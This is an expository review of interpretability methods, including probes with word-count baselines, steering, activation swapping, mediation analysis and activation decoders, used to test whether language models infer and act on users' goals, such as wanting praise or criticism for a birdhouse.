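Suppose a probe for bluntness scores 0.6 on each of two sets of messages. In the first set, people only hint at what they want, so word counts give a floor of 0.1, and the ceiling is 0.7. The probe recovers 0.5 / 0.6, or 83%, of the headroom between floor and ceiling. In the second set, most people say outright how blunt the reply should be. The floor is 0.55 and the ceiling is 0.95, so the probe recovers only 0.05 / 0.40, or about 13%, of the headroom.

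A probe can score below the floor, which makes *U* negative. Only a score above the floor is evidence that the activations hold more information than the simple inputs do.

For users' goals, the ceiling is usually below 1 because the message often doesn't contain enough information to identify the goal. Researchers who can't estimate the ceiling may set it to 1, which makes a good probe look worse. Suppose that when users write "It works now, I think", no one can guess what they want with more than 70% accuracy. If simple word counts reached 60% and a probe reached 66%, the probe would recover 60% of the true headroom, but only 15% of the headroom up to 1.

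Headroom can disappear for two reasons. Suppose *O* is the kind of object someone has made, and the model has to infer what she plans to do with it. If people want equally blunt replies whatever their plans, knowing the plans doesn't help predict how blunt a reply they want, so the floor rises to the ceiling. If the plans matter a great deal but the messages contain no hint of them, the ceiling drops to the floor. In both cases, a probe for bluntness could not show that the model had inferred the plans.

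### A network with known reference points

Garg tested the method on small transformers, the type of network that language models use, with a task for which both reference points can be calculated. The network has to combine the results of several studies of the same effect. Study *i* reports an estimate *x*ᵢ and a sampling variance σᵢ², which reflects how precisely it measured. The studies also differ from one another in their true effects, by an amount τ² that the network never sees. A good estimate of the overall effect gives each study the weight

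wᵢ = 1 / (σᵢ² + τ²)

so the network has to infer τ² from how widely the reported estimates scatter. In this respect τ² is like a user's goal. It affects what the right answer is, and the evidence for it is indirect.

The probe's target was the logarithm of the total weight. The simple inputs *O* were the sampling variances, and the full input added the reported estimates. Since Garg wrote the rules that generate the data, the best possible prediction from each set of inputs follows by numerical integration. Garg then tested the trained networks on unfamiliar data in which sampling error mattered much more. These are the results for the largest network:

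| Data | Floor | Ceiling | Probe score | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

The probe's score fell by more than a third, and the network's prediction error grew twelvefold. The ceiling also fell, because the noisier estimates contain less information about τ², and the activations captured about the same share of what remained. A probe for τ² itself dropped from 0.64 to 0.34, while its share of the headroom stayed near 0.85. Because the probe's gain over the floor roughly halved, comparing its score with the floor alone would have wrongly suggested that the network's representation had broken down.

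The network's predictions did get worse relative to those of an ideal method that is given τ². The network's error was 3% higher than the ideal method's on familiar data and about twice as high on unfamiliar data. Some of that gap is unavoidable because the network isn't given τ². The rest could come from the network making poor use of the information it had, which a probe can't detect.

The practical lesson for goals is that a probe may do worse on short conversations simply because their users have said less.

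### What the wording alone predicts

Garg also computed floors for four published sets of language-model probes, including those of Chen and colleagues. For the user attributes, a basic classifier learned to predict each attribute from counts of words, word pairs and short runs of characters, without a language model. In principle the text contains everything Llama received, so this floor measures how much a simple classifier can learn from the training conversations. Headroom above it is what the language model adds through computation or through knowledge from its own training.

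| Attribute | Chance | Wording alone | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe scores within the 95% confidence interval of the wording score, and every control probe scores slightly below the wording score. Counting words in only the user's messages gives nearly the same figures, so the cues are in what the role-played user writes. With a floor of 0.97 for education, a change of one percentage point in the probe's accuracy moves the normalised score by a third, so Garg compares the raw scores.

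A word counter trained on the conversations recovered 98% of the age labels, which is odd because GPT-4 recovered only 88% by reading them. The word counter may have learned habits of the two models that wrote the conversations, such as stock phrases they give to teenagers. To test this, Garg trained the word counter on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's. It scored 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status, and Garg attributes part of the drop to the style of the model that wrote the text. Style explains very little of the drop for gender, because a word counter trained and tested on Llama's conversations scored only 0.77. Llama's conversations apparently contain less information about gender. The corresponding scores for age and socioeconomic status were 0.93 and 0.97, so changing the writer did lower those scores.

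Garg concludes that the published accuracies neither establish nor rule out that Llama has a model of its user. The synthetic conversations are designed to display the attribute, so a word counter and a chatbot with a detailed picture of its user would both score close to 1. Telling the two apart would require conversations whose wording doesn't give the attribute away. Chen and colleagues also altered Llama's activations and saw its answers change, and the word counter's score has no bearing on that evidence.

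Other published claims hold up when the probes are compared with a classifier that sees only the wording. One study trained probes for truth on statements that compare numbers and tested them on statements about Spanish–English translations. The probes scored 0.97, and the wording-only classifier scored 0.49.

In a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, a linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty scored 0.74. Knowing who placed each disc, without tracking later flips, is enough to score 0.80. When the labels instead distinguished the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's, a linear probe scored 0.99, against a baseline of 0.81. The first probe did badly because its labels didn't match how the network represented the board. A probe for goals could fail for the same reason. For example, a model might directly encode whether a writer still plans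 to change her birdhouse, but only indirectly encode whether she wants criticism.

Floors are uncertain too, since a better classifier would raise them, and choosing a different *O* changes the question. Garg recommends that researchers fix *O*, *I* and *T* before looking at any probe scores, and report several floors when no choice is obvious.

### Controls for other errors

A probe can also score well by luck. An activation has thousands of numbers, and Kwon's experiment on praise and criticism used only 120 messages. With so many weights to adjust, some weighted sum will fit almost any labels on so few messages, including random ones. Testing on new messages catches most of these false fits, but a useless probe can still score well on a small test set. Researchers therefore shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure to measure how well a probe can score by chance. In Kwon's experiment,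 the probes from ten shuffles scored no higher than 0.61 at the three layers reported, while the real probe scored between 0.74 and 1.00. *Refit the Probe* (2026) applies the same control to small networks on artificial tasks. On a task with two equally common answers, its shuffled probes stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50%.

A powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this using parts of speech and an early language model called ELMo. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "birdhouse" might count as a verb wherever it appeared. A probe can get these tags right only by memorising them. The difference between its accuracy on the real task and on the random one is its selectivity:

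| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network scored only a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task and could memorise nearly everything, which is a good reason to prefer the linear probe. For goals, researchers could assign each object a random label, such as "criticism" for birdhouses and "praise" for scarves, and test whether the probe learns these labels.

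There is some dispute about what selectivity measures. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that scored 74% on random tags. That would make it the least selective of the methods compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper suggests that the activations themselves may make random tags easier to learn, so the control score doesn't depend on the probe alone.

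The random labels also have to preserve any correlation that the probe could use as a shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes states from different points in a model's step-by-step reasoning, where earlier states succeed more often than later ones. A probe could do well by detecting only the position, so the study also shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. In a chat, the corresponding shortcut is the turn number. If people tend to ask for criticism late in a conversation, a probe that detects only the turn number will seem to detect their goal.

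Even a highly selective probe still needs a baseline. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, takes high selectivity to indicate that a representation genuinely encodes the property, but a probe that had only picked up the word "blunt" from earlier in the message could also be highly selective.

Kwon's experiment guards against that in two ways. Each goal has eight phrasings, and the probe is trained on seven pairs of phrasings and tested on the eighth. A word counter scored 0.48 on the same test, no better than guessing. The final message is also identical for both goals, so the word at the probed position can't reveal the goal. Attention can still carry "blunt" forward to that position, so the test also needs the new phrasings. When the wording could leak, the probe reached 1.00 by layer 6. With the controls in place, it scored 0.74 at layer 6 and reached 1.00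 only at layer 24. Rising accuracy is better evidence of inference here than it was for the four user attributes, because word counts can't distinguish the goals in this test.

Goals also tend to occur alongside other features that a probe could detect instead. Kwon's writers who wanted criticism made an explicit request, and those who wanted praise mostly didn't, so the probe might have detected the request rather than the goal. When both groups made explicit requests, probes on four models still scored between 0.90 and 1.00, compared with 0.69 for the word counter.

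Emotional tone is harder to separate from the goal. Someone whose birdhouse is a present for her mother probably wants praise, and she also writes warmly. Kwon used both warm and neutral messages for each goal, then trained the probe on the warm ones and tested it on the neutral ones. It scored 0.83 on Qwen2.5-3B but only 0.63 on Llama-3.1-8B, even though a probe trained and tested within a single tone scored perfectly. Kwon interprets this as a goal direction that shifts with context. Anyone using the Llama probe would have to treat it as nearly useless outside the kind of conversation it was trained on.

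### Why goals are harder than demographics

Unlike a user's age, her goal can change during a chat, so goal probes need a new label at every turn. Someone who built a birdhouse might want praise in her first message and ask for flaws in her third. Suppose 30 of 100 users switch like this, but the labels record only what they wanted at the start. By the end of the conversation, a probe that identified every user's current goal correctly would score 70%, while one that identified their original goals would score 100%.

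Goals also come in degrees, and people can have several at once, such as wanting plenty of praise and one good suggestion. A separate regression for each goal, trained on graded labels, suits this better than probes that separate one group from the rest, which suit traits like age group, where each person belongs to only one. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) trains regression probes this way on scores for assumptions that models put into words.

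The labels are a further problem. People can state their age, which can be checked against documents. In Kwon's experiment, each label follows from a sentence that Kwon placed before the message, and no real writer wanted anything. A score of 1.00 shows that the probe's classifications match Kwon's interpretation of those sentences. The probe also classified 23 less formulaic messages correctly, but Kwon wrote those too. Real writers would disagree more about what such sentences mean, and some would describe their own wishes badly.

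Finally, researchers can't always separate a goal from its wording. Someone who wants to vent will do so in the message, and Kwon's word counter could tell venting from a request for solutions 79% of the time. A cleaner comparison used people with a difficulty who wanted either sympathy or practical help, where only the context hinted at which. The word counter scored 0.57, and the probes on six models scored between 0.71 and 0.86. By Garg's formula, with the ceiling set to 1, the probes achieved between a third and two thirds of the possible improvement over the word counter. These results are better evidence that a model has inferred something about its user than the 0.98 score for age, which a word counter can match.

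### Available information

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that a weighted sum of the activations can recover information about the goal. The model may never use that information. Garg cites earlier work in which probes achieved high accuracy on networks with random weights, which carry information about their input but have not learned to use it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) makes the same point about trained models, and cites experiments that removed the direction a probe had found and measured how the model's performance changed.

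A low score is inconclusive too, because a linear probe can miss information that a network holds in another form, as the black-and-white probe for Othello did. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* calls decodability necessary for a feature to play a causal role, but this is true only in the sense that the network must hold the information, whether or not a linear probe can decode it.

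A probe also can't show that the model is right about a real person. When 19 people used Chen and colleagues' chatbot with the probes attached, the readings of age, gender and education matched what they said about themselves 78% of the time after six turns. The accuracy figure can't show whether a mismatch came from the probe misreading Llama or from Llama being wrong about the person.

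## Changing the inferred goal and observing the response

To test whether the reply depends on the inferred goal, researchers have to change that goal inside the network, leave the user's message as it is, and see whether the reply changes. A probe can't show this dependence, and neither can changing the message. If the birdhouse's maker adds "be blunt" and the reply turns harsher, the model may have inferred that she wants criticism, or the phrase may just make harsh words more likely in the text that follows.

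### Steering, swapping and mediation

The simplest intervention is steering. Researchers pick a layer and a direction *v* of length 1, and while the model writes its reply they replace the activation *h* with

h′ = h + αv

The number α is the dose, and a negative dose pushes towards the opposite goal. Researchers can take *v* from the weights of a trained probe, or use a difference-of-means direction, which is the average activation for writers who want criticism minus the average for writers who want praise. The two directions often differ because the subtraction includes every average difference between the groups, while training adjusts the probe's weights to tell the groups apart.

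Swapping needs two messages. Researchers run the model on message A, save an activation, and insert it at the same place while the model processes message B. The literature calls this activation patching or an interchange intervention. A whole activation carries over everything that differs between the messages, so researchers often swap only the part that lies along *v*:

h_B′ = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

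Suppose each activation has two numbers and the first encodes the wish for criticism, so *v* = (1, 0). If A gives (3, 5) and B gives (−2, 1), the swap replaces B's first number with A's and produces (3, 1). The experimenter doesn't have to choose how large a change to make, because the model produced the new value for a real message.

When researchers don't know the direction, they can learn it. *Distributed alignment search* trains a rotation of the activation space so that swapping a few of the rotated coordinates changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applies this method to pronouns. The share of swaps that match the prediction is called the interchange intervention accuracy. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, counts each match as one piece of evidence for the hypothesis.

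Mediation analysis asks how much of the effect of the user's words passes through the inferred goal. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, traces its use inside language models to work by Vig and colleagues in 2020, who followed gender bias through a model's layers. Suppose researchers mix the words of one message with the goal activation of another and count the replies that list flaws:

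| The writer's words ask for | Goal activation comes from | Replies that list flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | Praise | 20% |
| Criticism | Criticism | 80% |
| Praise | Criticism | 65% |
| Criticism | Praise | 70% |

Changing both the words and the activation raises the figure by 60 points. Changing only the activation raises it by 45, so the activation is sufficient for most of the effect. But it is hardly necessary. When the words ask for criticism and researchers replace the activation with one for praise, the figure drops by only 10 points, so the words must also affect the reply by another route.

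Steering tests only whether a representation of the user's goal is sufficient to change the model's response, and only at the steering strength used. To test whether the representation is necessary, researchers have to remove the information, and even then a weak effect is hard to interpret. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites evidence that normally inactive parts of a network can take over when researchers disable another part. A model may therefore normally rely on a representation even if removing it barely changes the response.

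### When the goal doesn't reach the reply

Kwon, an independent researcher, combined the probes for praise and criticism with steering to test whether models act on what a user wants, in a single-author preprint from July 2026. The probe scored 1.00 on Qwen2.5-3B, against 0.48 for word counts, and Kwon found much the same on five other open models, making six models from four families. Versions of two of the models not yet trained to follow instructions scored 0.99, so models seem to learn the distinction in the first stage of training, on ordinary text.

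The writers in these messages more or less say what they want. Kwon also wrote messages that only imply it. Calling a birdhouse "a birthday present for my mom" implies a wish for appreciation, while saying it is "going in my portfolio" implies a wish for scrutiny. Probes on the six models identified the implied wish with 0.87 to 0.95 accuracy, compared with 0.65 for word counts.

Kwon then looked at how the models replied to 60 writers who wanted recognition. A program checked each reply against a list of phrases, and the reply counted as honouring the wish if it contained no offer of feedback. Kwon and two other people judged 60 replies without knowing which were steered, and the program's result matched the majority judgment 88% of the time. For each model, Kwon searched for the layer at which steering worked best.

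| Model | Honoured by default | Honoured when steered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

For the two smaller Qwen models and Llama, the 95% confidence intervals before and after steering don't overlap. The other three models mostly did what the writer wanted even before steering. All six encoded the writer's goal equally well, so a good probe score doesn't predict whether a model will act on it.

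The goal did affect the replies of the three failing models, although Kwon describes it as "discarded". The two smaller Qwen models offered feedback to 35–40% of writers who wanted recognition and to 77–80% of those who wanted criticism. A stronger tendency to offer feedback would explain this pattern just as well as the goal being lost before the reply.

Steering works at a later layer than the one where the probe first succeeds. In Qwen2.5-3B the probe reached 1.00 at layer 24, but steering there left the replies almost unchanged, at 67%. Steering at layer 28 raised the figure to 100%. Kwon interprets the gap as a stretch of the network in which the model has inferred the goal but not yet used it. Kwon acknowledges that the same gap might appear for goals a model does act on, and had no such case for comparison. Disabling the late attention heads one at a time didn't restore the missing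 behaviour, producing at best one more correct reply out of sixteen.

The difference-of-means direction at layer 24 failed, and larger doses tended to produce more unwanted feedback. Kwon's explanation is that the model wrongly offers feedback to the same writers who want recognition, so their average activation contains both the wish for recognition and the model's tendency to offer feedback. Using the weights of a probe at layer 30 as the direction worked. Since Kwon changed the direction and the layer together, it isn't clear which change mattered.

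The 98% figure is also limited because Kwon scored only the first 40 tokens of each reply. In a smaller test on Qwen2.5-3B, 3 of 24 replies steered towards recognition offered feedback within about 45 tokens, but 17 of 24 did when the model could write 100 tokens. The model congratulated people and then returned to its suggestions.

Strong steering also affected replies to writers who had asked for criticism. When Kwon steered these replies towards recognition, the share that offered feedback fell from 77% to 7% in one of the smaller Qwen models, from 80% to 12% in the other, and from 68% to 42% in Llama. A developer who used this method to stop unwanted advice would also withhold advice from people who had said "be blunt". On Qwen2.5-3B, an explicit instruction about the writer's wish worked nearly as well as steering, with 93% of wishes honoured. A vague instruction to consider what the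 person was looking for reduced the share of wishes honoured from 65% to 45%.

Kwon's results show that researchers have to check separately whether a model has the right goal and whether it acts on that goal. "Right" here means only that the goal matches the one Kwon assigned. Kwon doesn't claim that withholding feedback is always the better reply.

### From cues about the user to the reply

The group behind the dashboard for Llama-2-Chat later used mediation analysis on several open chatbots. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, an ICML workshop paper, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) again studied the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They measured how cues in the user's messages affected the chatbot's representation of the user, as read by a linear probe. They could trace this effect to single words by deleting a word and recording how the probe's prediction changed. They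 also measured how the representation affected the reply, by moving the activations along the probe's weight vector and comparing the replies to 120 requests.

The replies changed as they did when the researchers gave the chatbot the same information about the user in the text. As they gradually increased the representation of a user's socioeconomic status, the chatbot suggested more and more expensive items. This gradual change is hard to explain as general damage to the network, which would be more likely to produce nonsense than a slightly more expensive suggestion.

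Chen and colleagues conclude that the user model plays a causal role in the chatbots' responses. The two effects don't show how large that role is in an ordinary conversation. A cue can change the representation, and the representation can change the reply, even if most of the cue's influence on the reply doesn't pass through the representation. To measure the share that does, researchers would change the cue, hold the representation at its earlier value, and see how much of the change in the reply remains.

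The study also bears on Garg's objection that the earlier probes might have learned patterns specific to the models that wrote the training conversations. Probes trained on those synthetic conversations identified the self-reported gender of real Reddit commenters 89.5% of the time, without further training. They must have learned something that also applies to human writing, although word counts might also transfer.

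Inferring a user's attribute is different from inferring her goal. A chatbot that suggests more expensive items to a user who seems wealthy is assuming that she wants them. She may be wealthy and still want a cheap birdhouse. Changing the inferred attribute shows that the chatbot makes this assumption, but only the user can say whether it is correct.

### Stored or looked up again

How far an intervention's effects extend through a conversation depends on whether the model stores its estimate of the user or recomputes it when needed. Kamdar's (2025) research blog post, *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?*, examined this for users' beliefs rather than their goals. GPT-5-mini wrote 1,452 conversations about 121 claims, such as "honey goes bad". In each, the user believed the claim, rejected it or was unsure. The conversation then moved to other subjects for three to six turns before returning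 to the claim with a neutral question.

Kamdar trained probes on Qwen3-8B's activations at the last token of that question. For claims outside the training set, the probes identified the user's belief 81.7% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a word-count baseline and 33% for guessing. When Kamdar blocked attention from this token to the user's first message at every layer and trained new probes, accuracy fell to 38–40%. Probes for whether the claim was actually true still scored above 80%, so the block had not ruined the activations in general.

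The last token's activations start from that token alone, so any information about the first message has to arrive through attention, either directly from that message or through a later token that has already picked it up. Kamdar blocked only the direct route. Accuracy still fell almost to guessing, so the later tokens apparently passed on little that a linear probe could read. The model seems to have looked the belief up again in the original words. Kamdar cautions that a stored estimate might still exist in a form that the probes missed.

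If models treat goals in the same way, a reading applies only to the point in the conversation where researchers took it. Suppose the birdhouse's maker asks for criticism, chats about the weather and then returns to the birdhouse. If a probe found no wish for criticism during the chat about the weather, that wouldn't show that the model had lost track of her request. Researchers would need to probe at the end of her latest message, where the model is about to reply.

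Corrections would be harder to sustain, because changing the activation at one token leaves the original words in the conversation, and the model can use them again when it processes later tokens. A developer would have to change the activation at every token or add a correction to the text. The model could also return to an outdated goal after the user has changed her mind, because her earlier request is still in the conversation. If the system drops old messages from a long chat, the inferred goal may be lost too.

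Lookup also lets researchers check an inference. They can block one message at a time to find the one the inferred goal depends on, then ask whether a reasonable reader would infer the same goal from it.

Kamdar could not show that the model used the belief in its answers. Pushing activations along the difference between believing and rejecting a claim had no reliable effect on the answer's tone or length. One likely reason is that each claim had its own direction. The average cosine similarity between these directions was only about 0.15, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Kamdar also tried swapping activations, but an unresolved bug garbled the output, so that attempt doesn't show whether the model used the belief.

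### Routes that the model doesn't normally use

An intervention can produce exactly the predicted reply by a route that the model never uses on its own. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network of three hidden units. For an input *x*, the units take the values (*x*, 0, *x*). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network returns *x*. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0, so only the third carries *x* to the output.

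While the network processes the input 1, we swap in the value for the input 5 along the direction that mixes the first two units equally. The activations for the two inputs are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The swap gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap doesn't change the third unit, which normally carries the input to the output. Instead, it uses the difference between the two inputs in the first unit to change the second unit, which changes the output. Anyone who saw only the output would wrongly conclude that this direction carries the input.

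A direction for praise could be a mixture of the same kind. One part might track what the writer wants without affecting anything, which would explain the probe's high score. Another part might be constant across real messages but make the model congratulate people when researchers artificially change it, which would explain why steering works. Together, the two results would look like proof that the model acts on the goal.

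Makelov and colleagues found such a case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model reads that Mary and John visited a shop and that John then handed milk to somebody, and it has to name Mary as the recipient. To do this, it tracks which name came first. The researchers trained directions to carry this information in two places: the small neural network inside layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. They measured how much a swap reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", where 100% would leave no preference on average. They then repeated the swap without the part of each direction that doesn't affect later computation.

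| Place of the direction | Full direction | Without the disconnected part |
|---|---|---|
| Small neural network of layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Most of the first direction's effect depended on a part that could not influence the output by itself. Swapping all of that small network's activations at once did not reproduce this effect and slightly strengthened the preference for "Mary". The researchers could even find an effective direction there after replacing the small network's weights with random numbers. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all its effect when they removed the part that three attention heads important for the task don't read. They used this test because every part of the residual stream is connected to something later in the model.

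Researchers who developed distributed alignment search disagreed with this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). In their view, such directions reflect how networks distribute information and are not illusory. They also argue that the test rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, they apply it to the third unit, which everyone agrees is the real route. After they remove the disconnected part, the swap from 1 to 5 gives only 1.8.

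That number depends on the vector's length. Removing the disconnected part shortens the vector, and Wu and colleagues don't rescale it. Rescaling it to length 1, as the formula for swapping requires, makes the output 5, so the third unit passes. But the misleading mixture then passes too, because what remains of it points in the same direction. With either calculation, the test can't separate good from bad in a network this small.

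Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The direction in layer 8's small network changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of swaps, which they call a failure to find any structure. A measure based on preferences can also exaggerate an effect. If the probability of "Mary" falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference has halved, but the model still answers "Mary". Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several parts of a network often contribute to one answer, so a part that shifts the preference halfway is important. Wu and colleagues also object to a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, because it trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts.

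Verification needs to show whether the model's ordinary replies, produced without any intervention, depend on the inferred goal. Changing a direction that works only through a disconnected part of the model doesn't show this, and it matters little here whether "illusion" is a fair word for the effect.

Later work found the problem to be broader. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that common interventions produce activations unlike any that the model produces by itself. One of their examples is a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. One of its units computes

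max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

and stays at 0 for every natural input of either class. The researchers take an input of class B with *h* = (0, 0, 1, 0) and add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The result is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and its last number is lower than any natural input gives. The silent unit now has the value 0.5, and it alone makes the network answer A. The intervention worked, but by a mechanism that plays no part in recognising real members of A.

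The same activation can also work as expected in one context and fail in another. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class and a number that represents context. The altered input is classified as A when this number is low, but switches to the third class at a higher value where a natural input would not. An experimenter who tested only low values would miss this.

Kwon's most impressive result comes from activations that may be well outside the usual range. It used a coefficient of 1 on Qwen2.5-3B, which makes the added vector as long as the layer's average activation. At a coefficient of 0.5, the model honoured 82% of wishes for recognition, and the confidence interval overlaps with the one for no steering. At 1.5, the replies became incoherent.

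A method for finding a goal inside a network can be so flexible that it appears to find one the network doesn't encode. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) let the map between activations and hypothesised variables be any invertible function, whereas distributed alignment search allows only a rotation. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, such a map can match any network to any algorithm. In their experiments, these maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the Mary and John task for language models with random weights, which can't do the task. The map had learned to produce the right answers. A linear map avoids this result, but the test then assumes that the network encodes the variable linearly, so it could miss a user's goal that the model encodes in some other way.

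### Controls for artificial routes

Most of these objections have a corresponding control, and Kwon's study includes several. The most basic is to steer with random vectors of the same length. Kwon steered 24 replies towards criticism and towards recognition, and counted how many more offered feedback when steered towards criticism. The difference was 14 replies on Qwen2.5-3B and 16 on Qwen2.5-7B. The best of 48 random directions on each model reached 13 and 15, so the learned direction beat the best random one by only one reply on each model. Without this control, a researcher would greatly overestimate how specific the effect was.

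The learned directions failed the same control for people who had a difficulty and wanted either sympathy or practical help. They produced differences of 6 and 11 on the two models tested, while random directions reached 19 and 16. Probes had decoded which kind of response people wanted much better than the word counter did, so Kwon claims only that the models represent this wish.

A direction might also control the behaviour without any connection to the goal. To check this, Kwon fitted a separate direction to whether replies contained feedback, regardless of what the writer wanted, and compared it with the goal direction. The two were largely distinct, with a cosine similarity between 0.09 and 0.13, compared with up to 0.09 for random directions. To test whether steering merely made the model begin with "Congratulations", Kwon deleted the first sentence of every reply. The effect was just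 as large on Qwen2.5-7B, but the test was inconclusive on Qwen2.5-3B because the effect had faded in the longer replies.

Searching through layers and doses can also produce a good result by chance. For two models, Kwon chose the layer and dose using half the objects and tested them on the other half. The share of honoured wishes still rose, from 70% to 100% on Qwen2.5-3B and from 53% to 87% on Llama. For the other four models, Kwon chose the layer using the same messages that were used to calculate the table's figures.

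Swapping between real messages limits how far an intervention can push along the chosen direction, but the result may still combine unnaturally with the rest of the activation. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far altered activations lie from natural ones and repeating the test in different contexts. A stricter test projects the altered activation back into the natural range. In their example with the silent unit, this made answer A disappear, which showed that it had depended on an artificial route. They also added a penalty for unnatural activations to distributed alignment search on a 7-billion-parameter language model. Small penalties reduced the distance from natural activations without lowering accuracy. They warn that smaller deviations make hidden routes less likely but don't rule them out.

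Makelov and colleagues advise searching in the residual stream, which all of a layer's results pass through, and confirming by other means which parts of the network write to the direction and read from it. Kwon steered in the residual stream, so a disconnected part of the network is less of a threat there than the strength of the steering. The result of Sutter and colleagues suggests also running any learned search on a copy of the model with random weights, because finding a "goal" there too would mean that the success comes from the search.

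It also helps to test swaps between writers who want the same thing. Asiaee's survey includes causal scrubbing, a method that replaces activations with others that should be equivalent if a hypothesis is right, and checks that the behaviour stays the same. In the birdhouse example, researchers would swap the supposed goal component between messages from two people who both want criticism, one for a birdhouse and the other for a scarf. The reply about the birdhouse should stay critical and still discuss the birdhouse. If it starts to discuss the scarf, the component contained more than the goal.

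## Translating the inferred goal into words

A probe can distinguish only between the goals it was trained to distinguish. One trained to tell a wish for praise from a wish for criticism will assign one of the two to every writer, including a woman who posted her birdhouse to find out whether anyone would buy it. Researchers could train another probe for that goal, but only after somebody had thought of it and collected labelled messages. Many goals are also too particular for a label, such as wanting to know whether the birdhouse would sell but not wanting to be told to rebuild it.

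An activation decoder is a language model trained to describe another model's activations or answer questions about them. It can report a goal that researchers did not list in advance. Its failures are also harder to detect, because it still writes a fluent and plausible sentence about the user.

### Questions about activations

Decoders of this kind go back to LatentQA, a 2024 method. Its training data come from conversations in which an instruction determines some property of the text that follows. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. Researchers record activations from the conversation and pair them with a question, such as how the assistant engages the user, and an answer they know from the instruction.

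The decoder receives the activations *h* in place of some of its own word vectors, followed by the question *q* in ordinary text. Training adjusts the decoder's weights to maximise

E[ log p(r | q, h) ]

where *r* is the known answer. The model that produced the activations stays as it was. After enough varied questions, the decoder can also answer new ones, such as "What does the model think this user is hoping to hear?"

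A decoder trained on true answers about users can learn to report the truth instead of what the model inferred, just as a probe can.

### Revealed belief

In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce (2025) trained decoders to report what Llama-3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters believe about their users. Since nobody can look up a model's beliefs, they inferred them from its answers to follow-up questions. If someone asks where to renew a driver's license and the model directs her to an office in Tokyo, it has assumed that she lives in Japan. The researchers call such an assumption the model's revealed belief.

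To compute it, they add a follow-up question to the conversation and sample *N* replies. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, reads each reply and answers a multiple-choice question about which value of the attribute the assistant had assumed. One option is "none of the above". The question is repeated *m* times with the options in a different order, and the revealed belief in a value *a* is the average probability that the judge gives it:

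p(a) = (1 / Nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ(a)

Suppose a user asks what to wear to a wedding. One reply recommends a dress, and the judge gives "female" an average probability of 0.9. Another suggests dressing smartly, and the judge gives "female" 0.3. The revealed belief in "female" is then 0.6. Models also assume some things by default, such as that a user lives in the United States, so Choi and colleagues repeat the calculation without any information about the user and check that the belief is higher when the model has that information.

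They judge a decoder by three measures:

| Measure | What researchers do to the activations | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Nothing | The decoder's reading and the revealed belief |
| Control | Alter them until the decoder reports a target value | The new revealed belief and the target |
| Decoder-control alignment | Alter them | The new revealed belief and the decoder's new reading |

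Consistency compares the decoder's reading with the model's belief, and control tests whether the model acts on what the decoder reads. Choi and colleagues concede that a decoder could pass both tests without finding the model's one "true" representation of the user, which may not be well defined. They aim instead to predict the model's behaviour under as many conditions as possible.

The SynthSys training data cover 80 kinds of attribute. Each example has a system prompt, the background instructions a model receives before a chat, and a user's question that calls for the information in it. In one example, the system prompt mentions that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat. Choi and colleagues kept an example only if the model's revealed belief matched the intended attribute, which left 78,964 examples for the smaller Llama and 109,514 for the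 larger one. The decoder starts as a copy of the Llama model it reads. It receives only the activations for the user's question, so that it can't read the answer directly from the system prompt.

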